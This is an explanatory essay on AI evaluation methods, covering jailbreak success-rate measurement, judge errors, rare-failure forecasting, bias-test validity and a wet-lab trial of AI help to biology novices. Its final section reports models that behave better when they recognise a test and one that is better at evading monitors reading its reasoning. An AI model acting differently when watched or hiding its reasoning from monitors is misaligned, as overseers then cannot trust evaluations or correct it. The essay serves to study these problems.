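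Researchers also disagree about how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose one attack works on half of the goals and another works on the other half. The best single attack then has a success rate of 50%, but the share of goals that at least one attack achieves is 100%. Some papers have used "Top-1" for the first quantity and others have used it for the second.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are also a problem because the prompts about one kind may be much easier than those about another. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for political activities, which the company's policy prohibited. The critics checked the category's ten prompts against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. Several prompts only asked whether the model *could* do something.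 A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A person or a program, often another language model, has to judge which attempts succeeded. Let *α* be the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *FPR* the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the expected score is

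score = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly, but the measured success rates are 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, but also counts 16% of failed attacks on the first and 30% on the second as successes. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem.

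In results published by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A judge that follows fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The researchers also noticed that both judges often misclassified the distinctive safe replies of an older model, Claude 2.1, as misbehaviour.

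An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score by solving the equation for *α*, which gives (score − *FPR*)/(*TPR* − *FPR*). For the first system this is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 0.5. But the evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for each system by having people check a sample of its replies. Researchers rarely do this.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a model fails 0.1% of the time and the judge has a *TPR* of 90% and an *FPR* of 1%, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, more than ten times too high. Repeated trials make the problem worse. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfectly safe model tried 100 times on each prompt would appear to fail at least once on about 63% of the prompts.

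Fairness researchers study the same unequal error rates between groups of people, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Unequal errors can also distort a test for bias. Suppose a chatbot replies to one group in standard English and to another in a dialect, and 1% of its replies to each group are demeaning. If the judge detects 90% of the demeaning replies, but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones in standard English and 10% of those in the dialect, the measured rates are about 3% and 11%. The whole difference comes from the judge, because the chatbot demeans both groups equally often. Errors in the other direction could hide real discrimination.

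### What a test with no failures permits

Many tests for severe harm find no failures. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For a product with ten million uses a day, the limits are as follows:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
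|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number could be zero. A single failure in the test raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the test finds no failures but the judge detects only half of them, the limit doubles from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*.

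The limit applies to the mean failure rate, and the same test gives a much weaker limit for small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 clean trials used prompts in a certain dialect, the limit for its speakers is 3/200, or 1.5%. If they also account for 2% of real use, all of the 3,000 daily failures that the test can't rule out could fall on them. The test may offer no assurance about a single prompt. A prompt that makes up one in 100,000 uses would probably not appear among 10,000 trials, but at ten million uses a day, people would send it about 100 times, and it could fail every time.

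Both communities therefore have trouble with small samples, because fairness researchers need enough examples from each group and frontier-risk researchers need enough examples of rare behaviour. As in the ChatSearch example, they can test extra cases of the group or behaviour they care about and weight the results, but only if they know what to look for.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

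A test that finds no failures can still show which prompts came close to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of prompts. They measured the probability that each test prompt produces a certain bad reply, and how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

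Their method relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. They convert each probability *p* into a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, they assume that among the highest scores

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

for some constants *a* and *b*. They estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting *S*(*ψ*) to 1/*n* gives the score that about one prompt in *n* should exceed, which serves as a forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

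In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻³ (0.1%) among 100 prompts and 10⁻² (1%) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps doing so, the highest probability will be about 10⁻¹·³³ (5%) among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹ (13%) among 100,000.

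Jones and colleagues forecast the highest failure rate among *n* prompts, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold, and what they call aggregate risk. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one reply. If *pᵢ* is the failure rate of prompt *i*, aggregate risk equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). They found that it can be high even when no single prompt fails often.

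Their main experiments used prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes and models, the figure was 72%. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had larger errors. It also made the dangerous error of forecasting too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

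Despite those success rates, some forecasts were very bad. The average error over all the combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small (below 0.02 on average), but tiny probabilities matter to a developer who expects billions of uses.

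In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of tries. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that a developer gives a model and forecast how often it would choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

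The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the researchers drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. In real use, attackers change prompts that fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. It proposes training a model so that its riskiest behaviour follows a more predictable pattern. This could make forecasts more accurate for familiar inputs, but the training would need examples of the rare ones too.

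*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tries to measure rare failures more efficiently. The researchers altered a model to make it less safe, sampled harmful replies from the altered version, and corrected for how much less likely the original was to give them. If the altered version gives a harmful reply once in 100 tries, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give that reply, the estimated probability for the original is one in a million. This estimate requires far fewer than a million samples.

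In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. On two of three small models, it did better than the strongest existing method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might therefore reasonably choose the less accurate method.

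### Fairness research has its own worst case

Concern for the worst case extends beyond frontier-risk research. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and thought they would guard against ending up in the worst one. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

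The economist John Harsanyi objected that people in this situation should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so should choose the highest average welfare. Model A fails everyone 1% of the time, while an invented model C fails 0.5% of the time for nine tenths of users and 3% of the time for the rest. C is better on Harsanyi's view because its mean failure rate is lower, at 0.75%, but A is better under maximin because its worst-off users face a rate of 1% rather than 3%.

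Under maximin, a small gain for the worst-off users can justify a large increase in the average failure rate. For example, replacing C with a model that fails everyone 2.9% of the time would lower the worst-off users' failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point but almost quadruple the mean. Few people would want that, so evaluators usually need to see both rates.

Machine-learning researchers have turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples, and a small group has little effect on that average. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues appealed to Rawls in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) and pointed out that ordinary training can become less fair over time. If a speech recogniser works badly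 for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, which leaves less data about them for training the next version.

Worst-group training can fail on new examples, a weakness that frontier-risk researchers would recognise. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can learn its training examples perfectly for every group and still do badly on new examples from one of them. Once it has learned them perfectly, even the worst group has no training errors left to reduce. They got much better results by also limiting how closely the network could fit the training data.

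Measuring the worst group is also difficult. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time for each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests it on 200 prompts per group. The chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 2.5% or more by chance is about 65%. The highest measured rate therefore tends to exaggerate the problem when an evaluator compares many small groups. A search for the worst attack usually understates the problem, because the most harmful attack the testers find is only a lower bound on the worst one possible. Fairness researchers can check a surprising result by collecting more data on that group, but frontier-risk researchers have to think of attacks that nobody has tried.

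### Frontier-risk research needs averages

A worst case alone doesn't show how much harm to expect. Evaluators can extend the earlier calculation of expected deaths to compare common, minor harms with rare, serious ones. If people send a prompt *x* to a model *f*(*x*) times a year, the model fails on it with probability *p*(*x*), and each failure does harm *h*(*x*), then the expected harm per year is the sum of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over all prompts. For example, if a million people a year ask a question on which a chatbot fails 0.1% of the time, and each failure does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units. If ten people a year make a dangerous request that succeeds half of the time, and each success does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 5,000 units. The dangerous request therefore contributes more expected harm than the common question, but it would contribute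 less, only 50 units a year, if one person made it every ten years.

When a model's maximum ability is high, frontier-risk evaluators need to estimate these frequencies to decide which danger to address first. Jones and colleagues make a related point about tools that search for prompts on which a model fails. Such a search can find failures that are too rare to come up in use and miss some that will.

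### Two rankings of the same risks

The choice between an average and a worst case also affects how experts rank categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

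These answers give two measures. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an explanation of the study's charts, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels give a mean of 2.55. The likelihood of catastrophe is the probability of the most severe level, which is 5% in this example. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity if companies and governments take no new action, plus misalignment, which was not in the top five.

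| Risk | Mean severity | Likelihood of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |
| Misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% |

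The five have almost the same mean severity, but false information is much less likely than dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment also moves above false information when the five are ranked by likelihood of catastrophe. The intervals are wide and most overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

The two measures can rank risks differently, as an invented example shows. For one risk, experts give the five severity levels probabilities of 0%, 10%, 45%, 35% and 10%, for a mean severity of 3.45. For another, they give 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 20%, for a mean of 3.3. The first risk has the higher mean, but the second is twice as likely to be catastrophic.

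Mean severity also differs from expected harm. The scale treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, although it involves vastly more deaths. If the top three levels stand for 50, 10,000 and a million deaths, the first invented risk causes about 104,000 expected deaths and the second about 203,000, so ranking the risks by expected deaths gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood of catastrophe. Almost all of the expected deaths come from catastrophes, to which an average of severity levels can give too little weight.

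The study's probabilities are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. The categories also overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure.

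The ranking changed again when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Relying too much on AI came eighth out of 24, although it was twentieth by severity. The catastrophe figures are averages over experts who disagreed sharply. An average of 20% could mean that every expert chose 20%, or that half chose 40% and the other half chose zero.

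## Whether test results hold outside the test

A failure rate measures how a model behaved on the prompts and under the conditions of a particular test. Anyone who uses the rate to make a decision about a product assumes external validity, meaning that the rate holds in other conditions. Sociotechnical researchers distrust this assumption, so they want tests to resemble ordinary use. Frontier-risk evaluators deliberately depart from ordinary use, for instance by switching off safeguards, because they want to know the most a model could do.

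Fairness research and catastrophic-risk research both need their results to hold outside the test. A company that runs a standard bias test hopes that a good score means its chatbot will treat users fairly. An evaluator who finds that a model beats virologists at written questions suspects that it could help a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers have checked both kinds of inference and found them unreliable.

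### Early comparisons of bias tests with real tasks

Before chatbots, many language programs represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses had similar lists. A popular test called WEAT measured, for example, whether male words were closer than female words to words about careers. Researchers called this kind of bias in the embeddings themselves intrinsic bias. Extrinsic bias, or application bias, occurs when a program that uses the embeddings works worse for one group. Many researchers tried to remove bias from embeddings, hoping to make applications fairer.

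In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them. They trained English and Spanish embeddings and made them more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart. For each version, they measured the embeddings' bias with WEAT, then measured the errors of a program that used the embeddings either to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech.

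Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT rose and fell with application bias in only a few conditions, so it did not reliably predict that bias. For pronouns, the two had a moderate positive correlation with one common type of embedding and no correlation with another. For English hate speech, they had no overall relationship. WEAT's correlation with the gap in how much hate speech the program caught was moderately positive when the embeddings were altered one way and moderately negative when they were altered the other way.

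One problem was that the two measurements did not always concern the same bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT words taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns, but hate speech still showed little or no correlation. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero came with a gap of about 0.1 in the program's accuracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1), so a developer who stopped work when WEAT reached zero would have left a good deal of bias in place.

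In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared what they called "trick tests" of chatbots with more realistic tasks. They took three standard measures of bias about gender and occupation, which rely on artificial sentences or fragments such as "accountant is", and applied them to bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. For example, they counted how often a child who grows up to be a physician in the stories was a boy.

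One study tested seven models from two families. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three standard tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The results for the other family were similar. The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, so a model that writes fair bedtime stories may still write unfair language exercises. This makes it hard to replace the standard tests with a single realistic one.

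This was a small study of models that are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting them from users. Later studies have used newer models and more tests.

### Newer evidence on bias tests

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, seem to contradict the earlier findings. They measured how much more often a model picks an occupation when a sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she", first from the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations and then from its answers to a multiple-choice question. The two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher in each of four models. In similar tests of other biases, the lowest correlation for each bias ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

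However, these are correlations across 40 occupations within one model, while Lum and colleagues compared models with each other. Both results can be true. Suppose that model A favours men by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points for three occupations in a standard test, but by only 5, 10 and 15 points in stories. For model B, the gaps are 5, 10 and 15 points in the test and 10, 20 and 30 in stories. Within each model, the test perfectly predicts which occupations have the most bias in stories. But it is useless for choosing between the models, because B shows less bias than A in the test and more in stories.

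The size of the bias can also change while its pattern stays the same. In the largest model that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when they asked the question directly. They used the same artificial sentences for both measurements, so their results show that a bias can survive a change in the form of a question, which is a much smaller change than moving from a test to a bedtime story.

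Regulators and buyers often want to compare models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current tools allow this by running ten tests for bias about gender and occupations on ten leading models. Eight tests detected bias. The other two, including BBQ, found almost none because the models had learned to answer that the question could not be settled.

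The eight tests ranked the models by bias no more consistently than chance. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and random rankings would average 0.12. The direction of the bias also varied between tests. Models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between two equal candidates, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes when they wrote freely. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

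Some of this disagreement is noise. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and most did not rank the models consistently across two halves of their own questions. Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to see whether larger differences between models would help. Some tests became more internally consistent but still did not agree with one another, which suggests that they measure different things. This evidence is limited because the two most consistent tests were not run on the weaker models, and the study could have missed a weak agreement.

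*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with BBQ in a larger study, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The rankings from BBQ's accuracy score resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. In one of the paper's sample questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a company's report on a new model.

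Benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if they used the same kind of question and scoring. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared target concept did. Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations between safety benchmarks do not prove the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Even so, a company can't assume that a good result on one part applies to the rest.

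### From an association to a decision

A model may reproduce a stereotype when asked about it without applying it in decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied this with Chilean surnames, some of which people associate with the country's elite. Eight models first estimated people's social status from their surnames. They then scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

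Most of the models strongly associated the elite surnames with high status. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave them 62 more points out of 100 than it gave common surnames. But when making decisions, five of the eight models treated the two groups almost equally, and the other three did not consistently favor the elite surnames. The study therefore shows that a strong association can exist with almost no effect on a decision. The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its bias in decisions was only 0.2. With just eight models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the study leaves open whether associations predict decisions in general.

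The opposite error, in which a test misses bias that appears in more realistic conditions, is more worrying. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with simple hiring tests in which models showed almost no racial or gender bias when instructed to avoid it. It then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the same models showed differences in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models justified these decisions on neutral grounds, so their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

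A different remedy worked better. Karvonen and Marks used simple artificial examples to find patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns. This kept the bias below 2.5% even in the realistic tests. Whether a remedy developed in an artificial setting carries over may therefore depend on whether it changes the model itself or only the instructions.

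Adding realistic details does not guarantee external validity. No company made a hiring decision in this study, and human recruiters might have overruled the model or followed it blindly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, has the same weakness. Only one practitioner in each field reviewed its cases, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has established whether the disparities it measured would appear in real cases. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) proposes studying models in conversation instead, and finds patterns that are stable across several benchmarks. However, its eight million conversations are between two copies of the same model, so they also differ from ordinary use.

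The sociotechnical criticism of artificial tests is therefore well supported, at least where people use the tests to rank models or declare them fair. The evidence for the proposed solution, more realistic tests, is weaker. These often produce different results from artificial tests, but hardly anyone has checked whether their results match what happens to actual job applicants or patients.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

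Frontier-risk evaluators have done this kind of check for biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about problems in their own specialties. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) gives an example of why such scores may not carry over to laboratory work. Finding errors that someone has inserted into a published protocol doesn't show that a model can help a user whose experiment has failed.

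*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual filters for dangerous biology, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

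The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles part of the work of making a virus, though the researchers used a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

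The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The rates for single tasks below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
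| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. So few people completed the core tasks that one or two could change how the groups compared. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

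Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of people would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could be as low as 7% or as high as 26%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

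The AI group also got further on tasks that it did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on all but the last step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than separate experiments would be, because the same people appear at every step, and anyone who gets far into a task has completed all the earlier steps. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. In the cell-growing task, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

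The trial therefore found no large effect of AI on whether novices finished the work, and signs of a modest effect on how far they got. It doesn't show that novices could carry out a real project, with or without AI, because the researchers supplied the materials and laboratory and tested the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

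### The same kind of help at a computer

A second study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect. In it, 57 novices worked at a computer on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some participants alternated between working with and without AI, while others did a task in only one condition. Many of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial.

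Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. The improvement is still big, and well above the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

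On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, novices with AI scored higher than the experts, who worked without it. This comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants with and without AI did about equally well on only one benchmark, for which the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. AI may therefore help partly by finding the right source, though errors in how the researchers ran this benchmark make the result less certain.

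The two studies are consistent. Someone with a model can answer a written question correctly by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to turn its advice into skilled movements and judgements. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Models also often gave wrong details for the DNA task, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. The computer study is good evidence about novices who need information, but poor evidence about whether they can then do the work.

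### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them.

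The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, came closest with 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. These groups are small, so their order could be partly luck. But nearly everyone, including the people who know the laboratory work best, expected AI to help more than it did. Experts who infer danger in the laboratory from a high benchmark score may be making the same mistake.

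The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the risk if a later trial found the opposite, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. Most did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030.

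### A model's ability and its users' skill

Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers on the laboratory trial, discussed how to interpret it in a post for METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems. He points out that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well the participants can use it. The same model could later provide more help than the trial found if users get better at using it or someone builds better tools around it.

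A simple formula makes the point. Let *b* be the success rate without AI, *m* the rate that people would reach if they used the model perfectly, and *s* the share of this possible gain that typical users achieve. The trial then measures

success rate with AI = *b* + *s*(*m* − *b*)

Suppose that the success rate is 6% without AI (*b*) and 30% when users get the full possible gain from it (*m*), and that users in the trial achieve a tenth of that gain (*s*). The success rate with AI is then 8.4%, which a trial of this size would almost certainly fail to distinguish from 6%. If users later learn to achieve half of the possible gain, the rate rises to 18% without any change to the model.

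Some evidence suggests that users left a lot of help unused. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices using them. On one benchmark of research skills, the best model scored 0.61 by itself, while novices with AI scored 0.42.

Other evidence suggests that practice would not have closed the gap. People in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Their confidence that AI was helping them also fell between the second week and the eighth. The trial alone cannot distinguish limits of the models from users' lack of skill, but a future trial could do so, for instance by adding a group with much more training in using AI for laboratory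 work.

Despite this argument, Righetti thinks the trial suggests that the risk from AI in biology was lower at the time than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He thinks policymakers should consider the result alongside other evidence.

### How each side can claim the trial

Sociotechnical researchers can point to the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. A model that outscored most virologists did not detectably help novices finish the core tasks, and testing the model alone could not have revealed this. The result depended on what the users knew, what they thought to ask, and whether they could carry out the advice. Weidinger and colleagues make this argument for testing human interaction as well as capabilities.

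Frontier-risk researchers see the trial as limited because it measured an average result for novices who had only eight weeks. An attacker could be more skilled or more patient, and needs to succeed only once. The trial also used models from mid-2025. These researchers treat the progress on intermediate steps as an early warning, and they do not find the trial reassuring about newer models.

Both readings are partly right, because the benchmarks were a poor guide to what novices could do in this laboratory, and the trial doesn't set an upper limit on what anyone could do with AI. But a researcher who would have treated 40% against 19% as evidence of danger has to treat 5% against 7% as at least slightly reassuring. Otherwise the trial could only have raised the estimated risk, and there would have been little point in running it. The forecasters did better here because they stated in advance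 how different results would change their estimates.

The trial also combined the two approaches by using real people in a real laboratory, as sociotechnical researchers recommend, and removing the models' filters, as frontier-risk evaluators do. Righetti says the main barrier to more such trials is finding people who can run them well, rather than cost. Timing is also a problem, because four leading models came out during this trial and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on each model, but says this is reasonable only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release.

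### When a model recognises the test

People in a trial may behave differently because they know they are in one. Similarly, a model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This is an unusual threat to external validity because the test itself may change the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of tests as tests, and misbehaves at rate *t* in those and at rate *r* when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*r*. If *t* is 1%, *r* is 10% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluators measure 2.8%. If its successor recognises 95% of the tests and is otherwise identical, they measure about 1.5%. The successor appears to misbehave about half as often, although it would behave just as badly in real use.

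Results for OpenAI's latest models are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. The system card, OpenAI's document on the models' risks, also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). The drop in improper actions could be a real improvement, an effect of this awareness, or both.

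Evaluators often check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it recognises a test. This can miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. The system card also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a lack of visible signs may become less reassuring as models improve.

Bias tests are probably even easier to recognise, since few real users ask which of two people at a gym is strong when they have no information about either. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini would get opposite verdicts on its bias depending on whether the test asked it to make decisions or complete sentences. The paper recommends adding tests that do not reveal their purpose. Hiring bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, which might be because the models had recognised the simple version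 as a test. They did not check this, and the details could have changed the decisions in some other way.

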